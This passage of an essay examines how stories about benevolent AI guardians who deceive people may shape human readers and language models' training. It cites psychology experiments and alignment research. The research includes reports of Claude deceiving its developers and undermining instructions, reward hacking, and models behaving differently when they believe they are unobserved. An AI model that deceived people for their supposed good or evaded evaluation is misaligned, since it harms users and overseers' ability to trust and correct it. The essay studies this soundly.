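Philosophers and political writers knew most of this before Asimov, and kings had advisers who ruled through advice. The stories still help because they show how this might work when the adviser is a machine, and they are easier to remember than an abstract warning.

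### What authors can assume

An author can meet any of the five conditions in the worked example by writing that it is so.

| Condition | Asimov's Machines | Clarke's Overlords | Banks's Minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | They already plan the whole economy | They arrive with overwhelming technology | They run the ships, the industry and the weapons |
| Good values | They can't break the First Law | They treat people well, but serve the Overmind | Older AIs design and teach them to be decent |
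| Correct view of human good | Calvin takes it on trust | Clarke leaves it open | They rely on their own statistics |
| Lasting secrecy | Only Calvin and Byerley work it out | They hide their purpose for over a century | Many of the people they steer never find out |
| Stable values | The First Law stays in force | They serve the same master throughout | Other Minds watch for any that drift |

Authors also know what would have happened without the guardian, while a real guardian and the people judging it could only estimate this. Banks and Clarke never have to explain how anyone first builds a good guardian. Asimov relies on a law that no robot can break, but nobody knows how to write such a law.

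The most important assumption in these stories is that the guardian is good. The three writers can then explore whether a good guardian may lie, and they do it well. People building such an AI would face the harder question of whether it is good. If the AI hid, that question would be harder still, because people could examine it only beforehand, when even an AI with bad values would have a strong reason to pass their tests.

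## Experiments on how stories change readers and language models

An author can assume that a guardian is good without arguing for it, and readers absorbed in the plot seem less likely to object. Psychologists have studied this kind of absorption with stories about a murder, a starving boy and a fake kidnapping.

### Absorption and doubt

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, define "transportation" as absorption in a story, when a reader's attention, feelings and mental images all centre on its events. They measured it by adding up readers' ratings, from 1 to 7, of 15 statements such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it."

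In their first three experiments, 97, 69 and 274 students read "Murder at the Mall", in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The story never argues that malls are dangerous or that such patients need closer supervision, but the more absorbed readers tended to hold such views more strongly. The differences were small. In the largest experiment, the more absorbed readers scored 11.56 on an index of how common they thought violence was, and the others 10.78, a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations.

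Absorption may not have caused these differences, because Green and Brock measured it without controlling it. They tried to control it by telling some students to read like an actor preparing a role and others to look for words too hard for a fourth-grader (aged nine or ten), but neither instruction reliably changed how absorbed people became in the murder story. Several of the students looking for hard words said they got caught up in the plot and couldn't do the task.

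In the second experiment, Green and Brock also asked students to go back through the story and circle anything that rang false. Absorbed readers circled about 4 things on average, and the others circled about 10.5. Absorption may have reduced their doubts, or people who notice false details may find it harder to become absorbed.

The fourth experiment used a gentler story, "Two Were Left", and this time the word hunt did reduce absorption. A boy and his dog are starving on an ice floe, neither will kill the other, and a pilot rescues them. Afterwards students rated statements about loyalty and friendship from 1 to 7, including whether a person should lay down their life for their best friend. Those who had read normally averaged 4.86, the word-hunters 4.65, and 135 students who had read an unrelated story or none averaged 4.50. The story therefore moved normal readers by 0.36 points, and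 the word hunt removed more than half of that. All the readers together averaged 4.75, about 0.4 standard deviations above the comparison group. (Green and Brock give the sample as 258, although the groups they describe add up to about 300.)

This is better evidence that absorption changes beliefs, but the word-hunters also remembered the story slightly less well. When Green and Brock adjusted for scores on a memory test, the gap in beliefs between the two groups was no longer statistically significant. It remained significant when they used a different measure of how well people had understood the story.

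The fourth experiment concerned moral beliefs, so it is relevant to novels about kindly rulers. A reader engrossed in Gurgeh's match against the emperor in *The Player of Games* may be slower to ask whether the drone had any right to blackmail Gurgeh. But "Two Were Left" is three pages long, and a novel could have a larger effect or give readers more time for second thoughts. Green and Appel (2024) review research on absorption and list reduced resistance to persuasion as a possible effect. They also stress that absorption varies with the person, text and situation.

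### Knowing that a story is invented

Knowing that Banks made up the Culture may not protect the people who cite it from its influence. Green and Brock gave readers the same story, "Murder at the Mall", with different labels. They told some readers that it was a newspaper report and others that it was magazine fiction. In the third experiment they told a further group that it was a doctor's dream. The labels generally made no difference to readers' beliefs or to how absorbed they became.

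However, many readers had forgotten or misunderstood the label. In the third experiment, about a third gave the wrong answer when asked whether the events had happened. In the fourth, Green and Brock made students confirm the label before reading, and nearly all of them remembered it, but it still had no detectable effect. With only about 80 readers under each label, the comparison has a margin of error of about 0.2 points, almost as large as the story's overall effect on readers of 0.25 points. Knowing that the story was invented could therefore have weakened its influence considerably without Green and Brock being able to detect it.

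"Murder at the Mall" was also a true story, adapted from a doctor's book about how people die, so even readers who thought it was fiction were reading a realistic account of something that happens. Nobody has lived under a Mind, so a novel about one has to persuade readers without that kind of realism.

*Learning Facts From Fiction* (Marsh, Meade and Roediger, 2003) reports three experiments on how stories affect factual knowledge rather than opinions. People read short stories that contained information about the real world and, after a short delay, took a general knowledge test. They tended to repeat the stories' errors on the test. *Ironic Effects of Drawing Attention to Story Errors* (Eslick, Fazio and Marsh, 2011) reports that this happens even when the error contradicts a well-known fact.

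It is hard to stop readers from picking up errors from stories. *Learning errors from fiction* (2006) warned students that the stories contained errors, but the students relied on the errors just as much. Simpler stories, written for sixth-graders, should have left readers more attention for checking, but they didn't help either. A third approach reduced the problem without eliminating it. *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013) tested people's knowledge before they read the stories. The errors affected later answers just as much when readers had already known the correct fact, even when they had been as confident as possible.

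An AI researcher who reads Banks therefore can't count on expertise as a defence against the small assumptions in the books. But someone who repeats a story's wrong answer in a quiz may not believe it. Under time pressure, people may write down the first answer that comes to mind, and recently read answers come to mind easily. Readers could also correct a wrong quiz answer by looking it up, but they can't look up whether a superintelligence would be kind.

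### Two weeks later

If the influence of a story fades within days, experiments that test readers straight after they finish would exaggerate it.

Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, tested 81 people at the University of Cologne. They gave 58 of them "The Kidnapping", a 19-page story whose characters make claims about the world in conversation, such as whether exercise strengthens or weakens the heart and lungs. The story had two versions, each with eight true and eight false claims, and the claims that were true in one were false in the other. The other 23 people read an unrelated story as a baseline. Half of the participants rated their agreement with the claims on a nine-point scale straight away, and the rest about two weeks later.

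After reading a false claim, people agreed less with the truth than the baseline group did, by 0.34 points immediately and 0.61 points after two weeks. True claims made no reliable difference at either time. The gap between the two kinds of claim grew from 0.34 to 0.76 points, and this growth accounted for about 8 percent of the variation that the other factors in the analysis left unexplained.

The increase over time is less certain than the title implies. Part of the wider gap came from the true claims, whose ratings rose slightly. The effect of the false claims grew by only 0.27 points. Each of the two averages has a standard error of 0.13, so the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.18, and an increase of 0.27 could easily be chance. Appel and Richter have much stronger evidence that the effect lasted two weeks, whereas the effects of many advertisements and speeches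 disappear quickly.

Appel and Richter explain the growing effect by people forgetting where a claim came from. Readers have a good reason to discount what a character says, since the character is invented, but they may forget that reason sooner than the claim itself. Appel and Richter cite Marsh and colleagues' finding that people can usually tell which information came from a story soon after reading it, but do so less accurately a week later. Appel and Richter didn't test this explanation themselves, but they suggested that future researchers remind people of the source when asking for their opinions, since the effect should then stop growing.

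If stories persuade people more once they forget where an idea came from, that explanation fits Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis rather badly, because both keep naming the books. Someone who cites the Culture still remembers why he should discount it. The explanation fits better with a programmer who read Asimov at fourteen and now finds it obvious that a wise computer would hide a few things from its users, but doesn't remember where she got the idea. A study of citations would miss her because she would never cite the story.

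Appel and Richter used a questionnaire to measure how much participants enjoyed thinking hard, and a high score did not reduce the effect of the false claims. Green and Brock also found no link between this trait and story-based beliefs. Both samples were too small to rule out a modest protective effect.

### Killer robots and public opinion

In 2018, Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, published an experiment on whether films about murderous machines affect what people think of autonomous weapons, which could kill without a person making the decision. They write in Good Authority, a political science website, that both sides in the debate had assumed such films do. Campaigners for a ban use the phrase "killer robots" to get attention, and supporters of the weapons accuse them of scaremongering.

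Carpenter and Young asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, and half answered afterwards. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed opinions. Neither the label nor the question order had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. With 500 people in each half, though, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question is about six percentage points, so the study could have missed an effect of two or three points.

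People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The most committed fans in the sample, and only they, were more opposed still if the researchers had asked about the films first. The first result may only show that people who choose such films already differ from everyone else, since nobody assigned the viewing. The second is harder to explain that way, because the researchers decided who got which question first, and it suggests that a reminder of the films affected these fans' answers.

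The general public is therefore probably a poor guide to the influence of Banks. When a chief executive mentions the Culture, he reminds only those listeners who have read the novels. Most haven't, but the engineers he hopes to recruit may well have. If fans of hopeful fiction react as fans of frightening fiction did, a passing reference could make those engineers more favourable to a guardian AI without affecting anyone else. Carpenter and Young didn't test hopeful fiction, so this is a guess.

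Their respondents also answered questions about films in which the machines are openly hostile. The stories about the murder, the ice floe and the kidnapping involve no AI. The results therefore don't directly show how readers respond to a benevolent machine that deceives them.

Of the stories used in these experiments, "The Kidnapping" has the plot closest to fiction about benevolent manipulators. The psychologists Richard Gerrig and Deborah Prentice used the original version in 1991. A student called Brad believes that a radical group has captured him, but his parents, his friends and an actor have staged the kidnapping as a birthday prank. They lie to him for what they think is his benefit, as Special Circumstances does with Gurgeh. Researchers who used the story asked people about topics such as tooth brushing and mental illness. They did not ask whether the prank was acceptable, or whether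 a hospital or a government might do something similar for someone's good.

A direct test could use two versions of a short story about an AI that steers a city towards peace, one in which the citizens know what the AI is doing and one in which they never find out. A third group would read something unrelated. Researchers would ask readers whether a real AI should ever hide its influence, both after reading and again some weeks later. They would need about 100 readers per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in "Two Were Left", and about 400 per group for an effect half that size. They should also include a version in which the secret plan goes wrong, because readers of the first two might simply be approving of peace.

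### Rebellious machines as training data

Language models learn from fiction more directly than people do, and unlike Carpenter and Young's respondents, they have no ordinary life to compare the stories with. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge amount of text, including novels, reviews and arguments about them. Developers then teach it to behave as a helpful assistant, a stage called post-training.

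In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) dates to 26 January, Amodei noted that the text used to train models includes "many science-fiction stories involving AIs rebelling against humanity". Models could rebel, he wrote, because these stories could "shape their priors or expectations about their own behavior". A prior here is what a model expects before it has any specific information.

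Amodei gave this as one of several examples. A model might also decide that humanity deserves to die because people eat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game it can win only by defeating everyone else. He doesn't believe any of these outcomes is inevitable, but he argues that training is complicated enough for strange things to happen.

He gives a reason why fiction in particular might matter. Anthropic's researchers have found that pretraining leaves a model with many humanlike characters, or "personas", and they think that post-training mostly selects among these instead of creating a new one. A model might therefore seek power because it has adopted the persona of a villain who enjoys power, without having reasoned that power would be useful. On this view, training a model to be an AI assistant means having it play a character that novelists have been writing about for a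 century.

Anthropic's own remedy uses the same mechanism. Amodei says the constitution used to train Claude should give the model a concrete idea of what a good AI is like, much as a child forms an identity by imitating the virtues of fictional role models. He reports that this kind of character training carries over to new situations surprisingly well, but says there is no way to be sure. The comparison is loose, because the constitution explains principles and gives reasons for them. Even if it worked perfectly, that wouldn't tell us whether stories about good AIs would work.

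### Changing what a model reads

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by pretraining language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) on varying amounts of writing about AI behaviour. They trained some models on extra synthetic documents about misaligned AIs, and others on extra synthetic documents about AIs that behave well.

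Tice and colleagues found that extra pretraining text about misaligned AI made models behave notably worse, while extra text about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45 percent to 9 percent. Post-training weakened both effects but didn't remove them. Tice and colleagues describe their work as the first controlled study of the question, and recommend that developers consider a model's future behavior when choosing its pretraining data.

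Experiments that vary a language model's training text can show causation more cleanly than psychology experiments on readers. A researcher can train the same model again and change only the text, but can't rerun Demis Hassabis's life without Iain M. Banks's Culture novels to see what difference they made.

The result gives some support to Amodei's worry, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fiction. Online writing about AI also includes news reports, research papers and forum arguments, and a good deal of it comes from people warning about AI. Yudkowsky's essays could in principle teach a model to expect rebellion just as well as *The Terminator* does. To find out whether stories have an effect of their own, researchers would have to give one model stories and another essays, matched for word count and the behaviour described.

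Another limit is that the models have 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the systems that leading companies sell, and larger models may learn differently from the same text. A score of 9 percent also isn't zero, and it covers only the situations in the tests. Amodei mentions two reasons for caution about such tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that Anthropic was testing it, and another model behaved worse after researchers altered its internal workings so that it believed nobody was evaluating it.

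The amount of text matters too. Tice and colleagues increased the share of the documents they were studying, whereas any one novel is a tiny part of a commercial model's training data. If the Culture books total 1.5 million words and a company trains its model on ten trillion, the books make up about one word in seven million. Reviews, fan sites and interviews would add to this, and they might matter more than the novels, since many of them describe the Minds as an example of good AI in a few clear sentences. Such short descriptions can leave out Special Circumstances, which the novels portray over hundreds of pages.

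### A kind liar in the training data

Developers who add writing about good AIs to a model's training data don't need to remove warnings about bad ones, but they do have to decide which AIs are good. A developer collecting hopeful stories would probably include the Culture stories, because the Minds are generous, witty and fond of people. Those stories would also show a language model an admirable AI that manipulates foreign governments and hides its reasons from the people it recruits. Tice and colleagues compared writing about aligned AIs with writing about misaligned ones, and the Culture drone Flere-Imsaho doesn't fit neatly into either group.

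From a benevolent AI manipulator in fiction, a model might learn that lying is acceptable when the cause is good, or only that machines in novels talk in a certain way. It might also learn little, because most of its training text treats lying as wrong. Developers also apply their companies' rules against manipulation during post-training, which works against the first lesson. But post-training weakened the effects that Tice and colleagues found and did not remove them, so a company can't assume that it will erase what a model learned earlier.

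Two experiments that Amodei describes suggest that a model's view of its own motives strongly affects its behavior. In one, Anthropic gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil. Claude then deceived the company's employees and undermined their instructions because it believed it should resist evil people. The data led Claude to deceive for what it saw as a good cause, but it did so by making a claim about the company, not by presenting a deceiver as someone to admire.

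In the other experiment, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, decided that it must be a "bad person", and began to behave destructively in other ways. Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude that cheating was welcome because it would help the company understand the tasks. Claude could then cheat and still think of itself as good, and the other destructive behaviour did not appear.

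Stories about kind manipulators might work in a similar way, though this is speculation. If a model has learned to associate lying with villains, it may pick up a villain's other habits when it lies, and its developers have a fair chance of noticing. If it has instead learned to associate lying with the Minds, it could deceive people while remaining helpful and gentle in every other respect, so developers looking for hostility would find none.

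Tests that measure only hostility would therefore miss the most relevant lesson of these stories, that deceiving people can be good for them. A better experiment would build on the design that Tice and colleagues used, adding equal amounts of a different kind of story to the training data of three copies of the same model. The first copy would read about AIs that help people openly, the second about AIs that help people by deceiving them, and the third about unrelated subjects. Researchers would then put each copy in situations where a lie might do somebody good, such as advising a frightened patient who is likely to refuse a treatment if she hears all the risks. If the second copy hid the risks more often than the first, the stories would have taught it to deceive. The researchers would need to repeat the test after post-training. They would also need to read the models' private reasoning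 as well as their answers, since a model that hides things from people for their own good might do the same to the researchers.
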